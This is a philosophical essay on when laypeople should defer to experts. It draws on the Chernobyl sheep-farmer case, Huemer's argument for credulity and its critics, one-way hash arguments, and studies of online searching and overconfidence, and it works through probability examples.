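A layperson can have evidence that makes an expert's word almost worthless without casting doubt on the expert's ability. In *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, Leonard (2025) gives the example of a poison oak cleverly painted to look like poison ivy. A layperson knows about the paint, but Beth, an expert botanist, does not, and she says the plant is poison ivy. Leonard gives this example while explaining the view that an expert's word replaces a layperson's own reasons, which he goes on to reject. Even on that view, the layperson should not believe Beth, because there is no longer any reason to think she is more likely to be right than the layperson.

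Suppose that, with an ordinary plant, Beth says "ivy" 95 per cent of the time when it is ivy and 1 per cent of the time when it is oak. If she says "ivy", a layperson who started out undecided between the two would become 99 per cent confident that it was ivy. Now suppose the layperson saw the plant before anyone painted it and is 98 per cent sure that it was oak. The paint is so good that Beth would say "ivy" 93 per cent of the time if the plant were oak, and still 95 per cent of the time if it were ivy. When she says "ivy", the probability of ivy rises only from 2 per cent to about 2.04 per cent. Her word is evidence for ivy only to the extent that she is more likely to say "ivy" when the plant is ivy than when it is oak, and the paint has removed nearly all of that difference.

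The seeded clouds are a milder case because the forecaster's opinion still reflects the air pressure, the wind and everything else she has measured. The man who seeded the clouds should therefore be more confident of rain when she says 60 per cent than when she says 5. He needs to correct her figure, whereas the person who knows about the paint can practically disregard Beth's opinion. In both cases it is best to tell the expert. Beth could then scrape off some paint, and she would still be much better than a layperson at identifying what was underneath.

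### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where farmers graze sheep on open uplands called fells. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and other upland areas, and said the ban would last about three weeks. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers at length and describes what happened next in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992).

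The prediction of three weeks had a reasonable basis. In May the agriculture ministry had measured radioactivity of 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in samples of Cumbrian lamb, and the limit was 1,000. Nisbet (2026) explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the concentration in their bodies halves about every 12 days. At that rate, lambs at 1,500 would fall below the limit in about a week if they took in no more caesium. The scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium before new grass could absorb it, so they assumed the lambs would take in no more.

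That expectation came from research on lowland clay, but the soil on the fells is acid and peaty. Caesium stays mobile in peat, so the grass took it up and the lambs went on eating it. According to Wynne, scientists had studied erosion and how deep substances sink in peaty soils, but not whether caesium stays chemically mobile there. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. About 9,000 farms across the United Kingdom had come under restrictions, and the last restrictions were not lifted until June 2012.

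The farmers knew things about sheep and grazing that the scientists did not. Officials advised them to keep their lambs longer on the valley pastures, where there was less caesium. But a hill farm has very little valley grass, and one farmer told Wynne's team that it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep it out of the sheep. They spread different amounts on plots of fell, fenced sheep in on each plot and compared them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

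This was private evidence, and the scientists would have avoided a failed experiment by using it. But it did not concern their most serious mistake, the error about the soil, which Wynne does not say the farmers noticed. Some ecologists told his team afterwards that they had known about the problem and that the government had ignored their warnings. Wynne leaves open who knew what, but if the ecologists were right, other experts had the missing knowledge about caesium. Nisbet agrees with Wynne that the authorities disregarded what the farmers knew, though her account relies partly on his.

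The farmers had weaker evidence about where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the nearby coast, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by the ratio of slow-decaying to fast-decaying caesium, which was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. One farmer observed that the worst contamination was where steam from Sellafield's cooling towers met the hillsides. But hillsides also catch a lot of rain, so rain carrying caesium from Chernobyl could have left a similar pattern. Much of the farmers' other evidence concerned the secrecy after the fire, which was a reason to distrust the authorities but little evidence of where the caesium came from. Scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and that the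 rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers were right to doubt the official account, though their private evidence for a different one was weak.

Calling the farmers laypeople is also a little misleading, because they were experts on hill sheep, though not on caesium. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans re-examine the case using a theory that distinguishes kinds of expertise and separates having expertise from having a political right to take part in a decision. A farmer who objected to the fences was not challenging radiation science, and the general fact that clay binds caesium still held after the dispute. The scientists went wrong when they applied that fact to a particular place, and this is the step where people who live and work there are most likely to know something useful.

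### Failing to think of any private evidence

Someone considering the date of the Battle of Hastings might reason, "I can't imagine having evidence that historians lack, so I don't have any." This inference is only as reliable as the person's ability to recognize such evidence. It is strong for a medieval date, because the evidence would have to be something like a chronicle, charter, coin or grave that historians haven't studied, and people generally know whether they have come across one. The inference is also strong for facts that people can establish only with instruments. Someone who has melted lead to make fishing weights, but never measured its temperature, has no evidence to add to the chemists' figure of 327 °C.

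The case for accepting expert consensus without checking it is much weaker for claims about one's own body, work or surroundings. People take in information about these all day without meaning to, and they may not know which parts of it matter. A patient with leg pain who takes simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, may drink grapefruit juice every morning without knowing that the juice can raise the level of the drug in the blood and make muscle damage more likely. If asked whether they knew anything about the pain that their doctor didn't, the patient would sincerely say no.

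Before the accident, the Cumbrian farmers might have said they had nothing to teach a radiation scientist. Their knowledge of how sheep behave behind fences had no obvious connection with caesium until someone proposed fencing sheep in. Wynne found that the farmers were fairly reserved in criticizing the scientists on scientific matters but became outspoken when they saw how little the scientists knew about hill farming.

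Brown (2024) notes in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* that patients sometimes know more about their own condition than the people treating them. But people can easily overestimate how far this knowledge extends. A person whose back stopped hurting after a change of diet knows when the pain stopped, and the doctor has to take their word for it. The person does not know in the same way that the diet was responsible, since back pain often goes away without treatment, and doctors may well be better judges of the cause. Being personally affected by an issue also does not by itself give someone private evidence about it. Smokers know how their own lungs feel, but they can learn next to nothing from this about whether smoking causes cancer in general.

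The possibility that people have private evidence without recognizing it does not by itself mean that they should be less confident than the experts. Suppose the doctor of the patient on simvastatin is 80 per cent confident that the pain comes from exercise. Her credence would fall to 40 per cent if she learned that the patient drank grapefruit juice, and rise to 90 if she learned that the patient did not. She thinks that one in five of her patients drinks it, so her credence after asking would be, on average, 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.8, which is what it is already. Anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability may become more or less confident on learning the answer to a question, but cannot expect in advance to move in one direction on average. A patient who has no idea which facts matter, or which way they point, therefore has no reason to depart from the doctor's figure. The possibility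 of unrecognized evidence is still a reason for the doctor to ask questions and for the patient to answer them fully.

### Testing an argument that seems new

People who reject a consensus often think they have found an argument the experts missed. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that they are usually mistaken. Lewis defends a strong form of deference, on which people should hardly ever give their own impression of an issue more weight than that of any other equally capable person.

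Lewis gives the example of a student who has just taken an introductory economics class and thinks that a minimum wage must harm the workers it is meant to help. The student reasons that employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less to them than the minimum wage, leaving both sides worse off. In a poll Lewis cites, however, 38 American economic experts were fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. They can hardly have been unaware of an argument from a first-year course. It is much more likely that they knew of other considerations that the student had not come across.

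A layperson who thinks the experts have missed an argument may be mistaken, on settled questions as well as disputed ones like the minimum wage. The experts may know the argument and think it too weak to discuss, somebody may have answered it in a book the layperson hasn't read, or it may be irrelevant. A search of textbooks and review articles will often show which is the case.

If the argument still seems new, Lewis recommends forecasting how the experts would respond to it and adopting the credence they would then have. This applies Elga's rule for the man who seeded the clouds to an argument. Suppose the experts are 99 per cent confident of a claim, and a layperson thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument would bring them down to 40 per cent and a 90 per cent chance that it would leave them unmoved. The layperson's credence in the claim should be 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.99,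 or about 93 per cent. Lewis thinks people should lower their estimate of the chance of persuading the experts, because they are too fond of their own arguments. If the true chance is only 2 per cent, the result is about 98 per cent. So even someone with a promising objection to a settled claim should usually keep believing the claim.

The layperson can then tell the experts the argument and see how they respond. If they change their minds, the argument was as good as it seemed. If they consider it and barely react, the layperson should think less of the argument and forecast more cautiously next time. Writing the forecast down beforehand helps, because it is easy to decide afterwards that one never expected much.

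This test measures whether experts find an argument persuasive, which is a good guide to its merits only if they pay attention to it. Specialists receive many letters from strangers and leave most unanswered, so the sender can infer very little from silence. The scientists in Cumbria heard the farmers' warning about the fences and ignored it. Taken literally, the test implies that the farmers should have lost some confidence in what they knew about sheep. Lewis is wary of people who explain a rejection by saying that the experts are biased or unable to understand, because nearly every crank says the same. His suspicion is generally justified, though there can be independent evidence of bias.

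The farmers had better reason than most people to keep their view. Their warning concerned their own trade, in which the scientists had no experience, and they had made a specific prediction that the trial could have disproved. Someone with a new argument about the date of a battle has neither advantage, but can at least ask what else would be true if the argument were right, and whether anyone has looked for it.

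## What a layperson's own reasoning adds

A layperson without private evidence can still review the evidence and arguments that the experts have already considered. Teachers usually encourage this, and introductory philosophy textbooks tell readers to make up their own minds. Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that believing the experts is usually a better way to reach the truth. He notes that few people would tell a friend with chronic abdominal pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself, and he doubts that controversial public issues are different.

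### Huemer's argument

Huemer imagines someone who wants a true belief about an issue or, failing that, wants to avoid a false one. Many experts have published their views on it. They are intelligent and well informed, and they have spent a lot of time on the subject. The person is ordinary, with no exceptional intelligence and no important evidence that most experts lack. There are three strategies to choose from:

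- *Credulity*: find out what most of the experts believe, and believe it too.
- *Skepticism*: suspend judgment straight away.
- *Critical Thinking*: gather the evidence and arguments from all sides, assess them, and believe whatever they seem to support. If they leave no clear impression, suspend judgment.

Critical thinkers, in this sense, consider only the experts' reasons. They give the experts' opinion no weight if the reasons seem bad, and gain no extra confidence from it if the reasons seem good. Deferring to experts is called credulity, an unflattering term.

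For questions on which the experts agree, the argument has two premises:

1. People should use whichever strategy is most likely to give them true beliefs and spare them false ones.
2. When the experts agree, Credulity is more likely to do this than Critical Thinking.
3. So when the experts agree, people should choose Credulity.

Huemer supports the first premise by comparing the strategies to measuring devices. One device is accurate 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and a person can't use both. Someone who thinks 80 per cent isn't good enough might use neither, but nobody would prefer the 60 per cent device. Huemer thinks the same is true if the less accurate device is one's own eyes.

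For the second premise, he considers the three ways in which thinking for oneself can turn out:

- The person agrees with the experts, and is no better off than someone who believed them from the start.
- The person disagrees with the experts. They are still more likely to be right, because each of them is at least as reliable as the person, and the whole community is even less likely to be wrong.
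- The person cannot decide. They have then probably missed a true belief, and the reason is more likely to be their own oversight than a mistake by the experts.

When the experts disagree, Huemer recommends Skepticism. If experts cannot settle a question with all their advantages, an ordinary person is unlikely to.

He also raises an awkward problem for philosophy teachers. Suppose a student who has passed a course in critical thinking does his best to apply it to the nature of morality, and tells his professor he has concluded that moral statements do not express beliefs. Hardly any professor would adopt the view on the student's word. But if the student's method is too unreliable to convince the professor, it is hard to see why it should convince the student, who could easily learn that many others have used the same method and reached different conclusions.

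Huemer thinks laypeople should usually not combine expert opinion with their own assessment of the evidence. He argues that a layperson's impression should count for less than that of one typical expert, and there are many experts, so it would hardly affect the result. An ideal reasoner could still expect to gain a little by including it. But real people tend to give their own impressions too much weight, and Huemer thinks this risk outweighs the small gain. He makes a few exceptions, such as issues on which bias has kept many experts from seriously examining the evidence.

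### What a check is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how small the gain can be. A question has two possible answers, which seem equally likely at first. On questions of this kind, the expert consensus is right 98 per cent of the time. A layperson who works through the evidence gets the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and the layperson's errors are independent of the experts' errors. Over 10,000 such questions, the results would on average be:

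| | Layperson agrees | Layperson disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts right | 5,880 | 3,920 | 9,800 |
| Experts wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 5,960 | 4,040 | 10,000 |

Before checking, a layperson should be 98 per cent confident in the consensus. If they check and agree with the experts, their confidence should rise to 98.7 per cent (5,880/5,960). If they disagree, it should fall to 97.0 per cent, because the layperson is wrong in 3,920 of the 4,040 disagreements and the experts are wrong in the other 120. A layperson who always trusted their own conclusion would be right 6,000 times out of 10,000, compared with 9,800 for one who always trusted the experts.

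So people gain very little by checking and agreeing, though Huemer is not quite right that they gain nothing. Even this small gain assumes that laypeople reason independently of the experts. Those who learn about a subject from the experts' own books will tend to repeat the experts' mistakes, which makes both their agreement and their disagreement even weaker evidence.

A check can change what the layperson does only if acting requires between 97.0 and 98.7 per cent confidence. This means the harm from being wrong must be between about 33 and 74 times the benefit of being right. A quiz contestant should give the experts' answer whatever the check suggests, while someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom should leave it alone even if they are 98.7 per cent confident that it is safe.

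Even then, the benefit of checking is modest. If acting on a correct consensus gains £10 and acting on a wrong one loses £400, acting is worthwhile only above about 97.6 per cent confidence. A layperson who always acts on the consensus gains £1.80 on average (0.98 × £10 − 0.02 × £400). One who checks first and acts only if they agree with the experts gains £2.68 (0.588 × £10 − 0.008 × £400). Checking therefore adds 88 pence on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes little time.

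By contrast, a quick, decisive check, such as taking a minute to redo a sum, may well be worth doing. Suppose the experts have published a total that is 98 per cent likely to be correct, and a layperson with a calculator adds up the same figures with 99.9 per cent reliability. If the layperson gets a different total, the published one has less than a 5 per cent chance of being correct. In general, when there are two possible answers and errors are independent, a disagreement should change the layperson's mind only if the check is more reliable than the consensus. This is Huemer's rule about measuring devices again.

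A layperson can easily check whether a quotation appears on the page that an author cites, but such checks usually test only one publication. An addition error in a single study of smokers would be worth reporting, but it would cast little doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, which many other studies support. Laypeople rarely have an easy, decisive way to check a basic fact.

### Critics of the argument

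Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, accepts that people should sometimes defer but thinks Huemer's argument covers very few cases. One objection is that Huemer hardly describes critical thinking, whose reliability depends on whether the thinker can spot fallacies, test whether an argument is valid and recognize bias. This is a fair point, and it also applies to the 60 per cent in the example, since the statistician reading a medical trial might do far better. Still, general skill in reasoning does not replace knowledge of a subject, and someone who can name every fallacy may not know how to date a charter.

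Another objection is that people must think critically to defer sensibly, because they have to find the experts, judge their sources and work out what most experts believe. Vaidya refers readers to Juho Ritola, who developed this point in 2012 while defending what he calls Reasonable Credulity. A conference paper, *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013), similarly objects that real critical thinkers do not reject all reliance on authority, and that Huemer's notion of responsibility is too individualistic. Huemer can accept most of this, because he argued against judging the first-order evidence for oneself, and deciding whom to trust is a different task. A patient who checks a surgeon's qualifications has thought critically about the surgeon without forming an opinion about anatomy.

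Vaidya also worries about what would happen if everyone deferred. Novices sometimes think of counterexamples that specialists have missed, and people who never practise judging evidence will never become experts. Huemer had considered a similar worry about training future philosophers, and replied that very few students become philosophers and that a future benefit does not make a student's present belief more rational. The second reply is better. A trainee historian can practise on the sources for 1066 without doubting the date in the meantime, and a novice with a counterexample can show it to the experts before believing it.

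Vaidya's most important objection is that diagnosing an illness is largely a matter of fact, whereas gun control and abortion also involve conflicting values. It is unclear whether anyone is an expert on values. Vaidya cites an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which even professional philosophers judged moral cases differently depending on the order in which they saw them. A patient can usually tell whether a treatment worked, but moral advice has no comparable test. This is a strong objection to Huemer's use of the medical analogy, but it does not apply to basic facts, which contain no value judgments.

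The economist David Friedman objects that an expert's knowledge rarely covers a whole issue. A climatologist can predict temperatures but may know little about economics or crop yields, both of which matter for climate policy. Friedman recommends reading capable people on each side and rejecting those who argue badly or dishonestly. Spotting a bad argument often takes no special knowledge. For example, someone may argue that the death penalty does not deter murder because American states that have it also have more murders. An educated reader can see that a high murder rate may instead be the reason a state has the death penalty. But a claim can be true even when someone argues for it badly, and most settled claims have some incompetent defenders.

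Friedman also warns that if most people deferred to experts, partisans would have a strong incentive to control who counts as an expert. This worry is serious for questions with political consequences, but less so for questions like the melting point of lead, where nobody has much to gain from controlling the accepted answer.

In a comment on Friedman's post, Huemer agreed that Friedman should think such issues through for himself, but added that "there are very few David Friedmans in the world" and that most people who tried it would go wrong. Friedman accepted that they had been writing for different readers. Both also defer to climate scientists about warming itself. Huemer thinks people should ask them whether the planet is warming and why, and Friedman calls their consensus on future temperatures a better guess than he could make himself.

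Huemer's argument may also undermine itself. Most philosophers who study reasoning seem to favour critical thinking, so people who follow his advice should apparently reject that advice. He answers that he is addressing the experts, who must judge the argument on its merits before a new consensus can form for others to accept. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a layperson who takes his advice should not be persuaded by his argument until the experts change their minds.

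### Believing a fact and understanding it

Huemer considers whether critical thinking might serve goals other than true belief, namely reasonable belief and knowledge, and argues that deference serves both at least as well. He does not discuss understanding, which deference serves less well. A pupil who looks up the melting points of lead and iron knows that iron's is much higher, but not why. Trusting chemists more would not give the pupil this understanding, which requires following the explanation.

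Vaidya distinguishes *assent* from mere *agreement*. People assent to a conclusion if they understand it and its premises, think the premises support it, and believe it for that reason. Those who give in to pressure or misunderstand the argument merely agree. Vaidya thinks a democracy should seek its citizens' assent to public policy, which requires them to think critically. But it would be unreasonable to demand assent to every basic fact on which a policy depends. A voter can understand the case for a smoking ban while taking the link between smoking and cancer on trust.

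Understanding why a fact is true can also help people apply it correctly. In Cumbria, someone who knew that clay binds caesium by trapping it between mineral layers would have had a reason to ask what happens in peat.

A layperson can still reasonably believe experts before understanding their reasoning. Mathematics students usually believe a theorem before they have worked through the proof. When they get stuck, they rightly look for their own mistake. Their trust in the result helps them notice when they have misunderstood something.

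### When an argument makes authority redundant

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) holds that someone who fully knows the argument for a claim learns very little more from the standing of the person who made it. One piece of evidence *screens off* another if, once you know the first, the second no longer changes the probability of the claim. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it is running there is a 90 per cent chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90 per cent whether or not they know that it is night, because the hour matters only through its effect on whether the sprinkler is running.

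Yudkowsky thinks authority works in the same way, and draws a causal graph that amounts to this:

truth → argument → expert belief

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and the experts come to believe it because of them. As in Moretti's proof, a layperson who knows only what the experts believe can infer that there is probably a good argument. For a person who already has the argument, the experts' belief adds nothing:

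P(claim is true | argument, expert belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Yudkowsky gives the example of a famous geologist and a juvenile delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, the geologist deserves far more credence. If both give equally good technical arguments, with references that turn out to be accurate, the geologist's advantage nearly disappears.

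Yudkowsky assumes that the listener knows enough to follow the arguments, since otherwise they are "just impressive noises". Laypeople who cannot judge an argument know only how good it seems to them, not how good it is. On the graph, their impression belongs on a separate branch, which also starts at the argument. The impression is an unreliable guide to the argument's quality, and the experts' belief is a much better one, so the impression cannot make the experts' belief redundant. In the example with 10,000 questions, the layperson's impression added almost nothing to the consensus.

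Even competent listeners cannot completely ignore authority. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a step in the argument may take decades of experience. Yudkowsky would believe a statement about probability slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from himself. But he also found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, which anyone who can do the algebra can check. The evidence for global warming is much harder to check. In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky warned that there are so many relevant observations that people who tried to check them would be "even more doomed" than people trying to decide which authority to trust.

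### Persuasive arguments for false claims

Some arguments for false claims are quick to state but slow to refute, and laypeople are particularly bad at judging them. Julian Sanchez (2009), in *Climate Change and Argumentative Fallacies*, called them *one-way hash arguments*, after a technique in cryptography that is similarly hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large primes very quickly, but it takes far longer to recover them from the product.

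A familiar example is the one-sentence argument that life cannot have evolved because, according to the second law of thermodynamics, disorder always increases. Many listeners will lose interest before a physicist can finish refuting it, which requires explaining what entropy is, why the law allows entropy to fall in one place if it rises elsewhere, and how the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat.

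Sanchez observes that a misleading argument must not be too simple, or people will assume that the other side already has an answer. It works best when it is just complicated enough to feel like an insight. The person making it only needs to sound plausible, whereas an honest opponent may have to introduce difficult concepts. Sanchez thinks he could often make a convincing case for nonsense to educated people on any topic he knows well. He concludes that people who judge such arguments on their merits outside their own fields will go wrong more often than people who judge the credibility of those making them.

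A reader of Crooked Timber's *Making a hash of it* (2009) found the idea convincing but jokingly asked how to be sure that it was not itself a one-way hash argument. The question is also serious, because people can use the label to dismiss any argument they dislike, and plenty of good arguments are short and take a long time to dispute. The idea explains why a layperson's failure to find a flaw means so little, but it does not help anyone tell which arguments are flawed.

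The blogger Scott Alexander had the same difficulty with ancient history, as he describes in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other unorthodox writers. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so they could not all be right. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in this field and decided to believe the professors.

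Psychologists call giving up after repeated failures "learned helplessness". Alexander applies the term to people who have learned that they cannot judge the arguments in some field and so refuse to let arguments change their minds. He defends this as correct reasoning about probability. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion. The layperson's judgement is then a check that is right only half the time, and in the earlier example it would leave them 98 per cent confident in the consensus whichever way it came out.

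The policy of ignoring arguments is only as good as the beliefs a person already has. Alexander mentions that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds strange, and a person who grew up there and ignored all arguments would go on believing in horoscopes. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he thinks somebody has to keep taking unusual arguments seriously, because otherwise nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong.

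### Experiments on searching online

Huemer assumed, without measuring it, that ordinary people's own research is less reliable than expert opinion. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested one common kind of research, searching online, in five experiments in the United States. They asked people to rate popular news articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine, and encouraged or required some participants to search online first. For each article, the researchers treated the most common rating among professional fact-checkers as correct.

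In every experiment, searching made people more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true:

| Experiment | Comparison | Increase in ratings of "true" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People encouraged to search and people who were not | 5.7 |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | 7.1 |
| 3 | As in 2, months after publication | 6.6 |
| 4 | As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 |
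| 5 | People required to search on Google and people who were not | 10.7 |

In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of the people who had correctly rated a false article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly rated one as true changed their answer to "false".

In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their search results. When they looked into a false article, 38 per cent saw at least one unreliable news source, compared with 15 per cent for true articles. Searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable source 77 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included the full phrase, 63 per cent returned an unreliable source, while searches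 for "famine" without "engineered" returned none.

The increase in false beliefs occurred mainly among people who saw unreliable results. The participants chose their own search terms, so the results may not have caused the increase. Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, though the effect was small or absent for true articles from mainstream sources. So part of the effect of searching was to make people more likely to believe whatever they had read.

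These results are uncertain, partly because the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose rating would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effect had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports a result in the opposite direction. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, though they had not found the videos very credible to begin with.

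The experiments have limited bearing on basic facts because they used popular news articles, most of them a few days old, about which even professionals disagreed. Someone who searches for the date of the Battle of Hastings will find decades of reliable material, though they will be learning what historians think, not checking it independently. The danger of being misled is greater for someone who has just read an attack on a settled claim and searches for the attack's distinctive phrases. The results also show that more effort does not always make people more accurate, though Huemer's critics sometimes seem to assume that it does.

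### Overconfidence and rejecting a consensus

A layperson who disagrees with the experts has to estimate how reliable their own judgment is, and people who reject a consensus may be especially bad at this. In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) describe earlier studies in which the strongest opponents of genetically modified food or vaccines tended to know little about the science but believed that they understood it. Researchers have since reported the same pattern for a range of other scientific issues, though not for all. This suggests that such people are reacting to what they think they know rather than to a fear of the unknown.

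Fonseca and colleagues partly replicated these findings in a survey of 2,051 randomly selected adults in the United Kingdom. People rated their own understanding, answered 12 true-or-false questions and responded to statements about genetics, such as the claim that those in charge of new developments cannot be trusted. People with strongly negative attitudes and people with strongly positive ones were both confident that they understood the science, but only the strong supporters' scores justified their confidence. Feeling that one understands the science is therefore a poor guide to which side to take.

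Negative attitudes were only weakly correlated with overconfidence, at 0.10 for the statement about trust and 0.17 for one about exaggerated benefits. Few people held the most negative views, 47 on the first statement and 29 on the second. Across the whole sample, self-ratings and scores had a correlation of 0.47, so people had some ability to judge their own knowledge. The strongest opponents of genetically modified food knew less than its strongest supporters, but they were not the least knowledgeable group. People who refused a COVID-19 vaccine scored lower than people who accepted one, but did not rate their understanding any higher.

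Ignorance and overconfidence cannot explain all rejection of science. According to *Due deference to denialism*, political allegiance, rather than knowledge or rationality, predicts what people believe on issues such as climate change. Climate sceptics who know a lot about science are quite good at identifying what climate scientists believe, but still reject it.

These surveys concern controversial subjects, and some of the statements in them are not basic facts. For example, whether to trust the people in charge of genetics is partly a judgment about their motives. The results are also only correlations. Overconfidence may lead people to reject a consensus, but people may also reject one first and then persuade themselves that they understand the subject.

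Overconfidence matters a great deal, though, when people weigh their own judgment against the experts'. Suppose the layperson in the earlier example is right 60 per cent of the time but believes the figure is 99 per cent. If they disagree with the experts, they should still be 97 per cent confident in the consensus. Because they overestimate their own accuracy, they will be only 33 per cent confident in it and will conclude that the experts are probably wrong.

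## Whether expert judgment replaces one's own reasons or is weighed with them

Huemer advised laypeople to set aside their own assessment mainly because they would overrate it, and he allowed that an ideal reasoner could gain a little by including it. Some philosophers go further and think that once a layperson knows what an expert believes, it is irrational for the layperson to use their own assessment, however carefully they weigh it. Others reply that an expert's word is always one piece of evidence among others, though often a very strong one.

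### The two views

On the first view, *preemption*, an authority's judgment replaces the layperson's own reasons. An authority here is someone the layperson has good reason to regard as an expert and as much better placed to judge the question. On this view, if the authority is 90 per cent confident of a claim, the layperson should be 90 per cent confident too. Leonard quotes three versions of the view. Linda Zagzebski, who adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, holds that an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". Arnon Keren holds that an expert's word gives people a reason to believe the claim and also a second-order reason to disregard their other evidence about it. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann say that this other evidence becomes "rationally unusable".

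The layperson still has the reasons that expert judgment replaces. Zagzebski compares them to the other reasons of a driver who stops at a traffic light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry and afraid of a fine, but does not weigh one against the other before braking.

Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, defends the *adviser view*, on which people should always weigh an expert's testimony with the rest of their evidence. She models the adviser on an expert witness at a trial. Jurors often hear experts from both sides and must base their verdict on everything they have heard, and no judge tells them that one expert's word overrides the rest. Lackey also expects an adviser to explain things and answer questions, not just assert a conclusion. Leonard, who also holds the adviser view, thinks that a virologist's word about a vaccine is much better evidence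 than a student's, but still the same kind of evidence.

Accepting the adviser view does not require trusting experts less. Lackey argues that someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue can still have something to weigh when they ask a forensic scientist about it, namely evidence about how reliable the scientist is. An expert's testimony can also weigh so heavily that it "virtually guarantees" that the layperson will believe it.

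### Arguments from track records and from trust

Raz's main argument for preemption concerns how often people get things right. Suppose a person makes more mistakes on some subject than an authority, and leans towards the authority's answers but sometimes follows their own judgment instead. In those cases they still make mistakes at their own, higher rate. Raz concludes that they can match the authority's record only by following the authority every time.

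Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which subjects predict whether a light will flash green or red. If it is green 75 per cent of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to match the frequencies, guessing green on about three-quarters of the trials, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey objects that people could always follow an authority without discarding their own reasons, if they gave the authority's word enough weight to outweigh those reasons every time. Grundmann replies in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* that the weight should reflect how trustworthy the authority is, so people can't choose it to get the result they want. He imagines an expert who is 55 per cent confident of a claim and a layperson who is 10 per cent confident of it. Laypeople who consider the expert twice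 as trustworthy as themselves would take a weighted average, ⅔ × 0.55 + ⅓ × 0.10 = 0.40. They would then think the claim more likely false than true, even though the expert thinks it slightly more likely true.

But averaging is a poor way to weigh evidence here. If the layperson knows that the expert has already considered the same evidence and judged it well, that evidence should not move the layperson away from 55 per cent, because the expert's figure already includes it and averaging would count it twice. The track record argument works against careless weighing, but not against weighing as such. In the earlier example with 10,000 questions, a layperson who weighed correctly would have sided with the experts every time, since the consensus was 97 per cent likely to be right even when the two disagreed.

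Keren argues instead from the nature of trust. To take someone's word for something is to stop guarding against their being wrong, so a person who still weighs their own evidence as a precaution does not really take the other's word for it. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren's argument leaves open whether it is rational to trust an expert so completely.

### Rebutting and undercutting

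Grundmann's second argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of *defeaters*, which are reasons that take away a belief's justification. Suppose Fred believes that some widgets are red because they look red, but the person who painted them tells him they are white. The painter's statement is a *rebutting* defeater because it is evidence that the widgets are not red, and Fred has to weigh it against what he sees.

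Now suppose a trustworthy colleague instead tells Fred that a red light is shining on the widgets. This is an *undercutting* defeater. The colleague has not said what colour the widgets are, and they may well be red. But white widgets would also look red in that light, so Fred can no longer use the widgets' appearance as evidence of their colour.

Rebutted evidence keeps its weight and may still outweigh the opposing evidence if Fred finds more on the same side, but undercut evidence has no weight. However often Fred and his friends looked at the widgets, he would gain no reason to doubt the colleague. He would need evidence that doesn't depend on how the widgets look, such as news that the colleague was lying.

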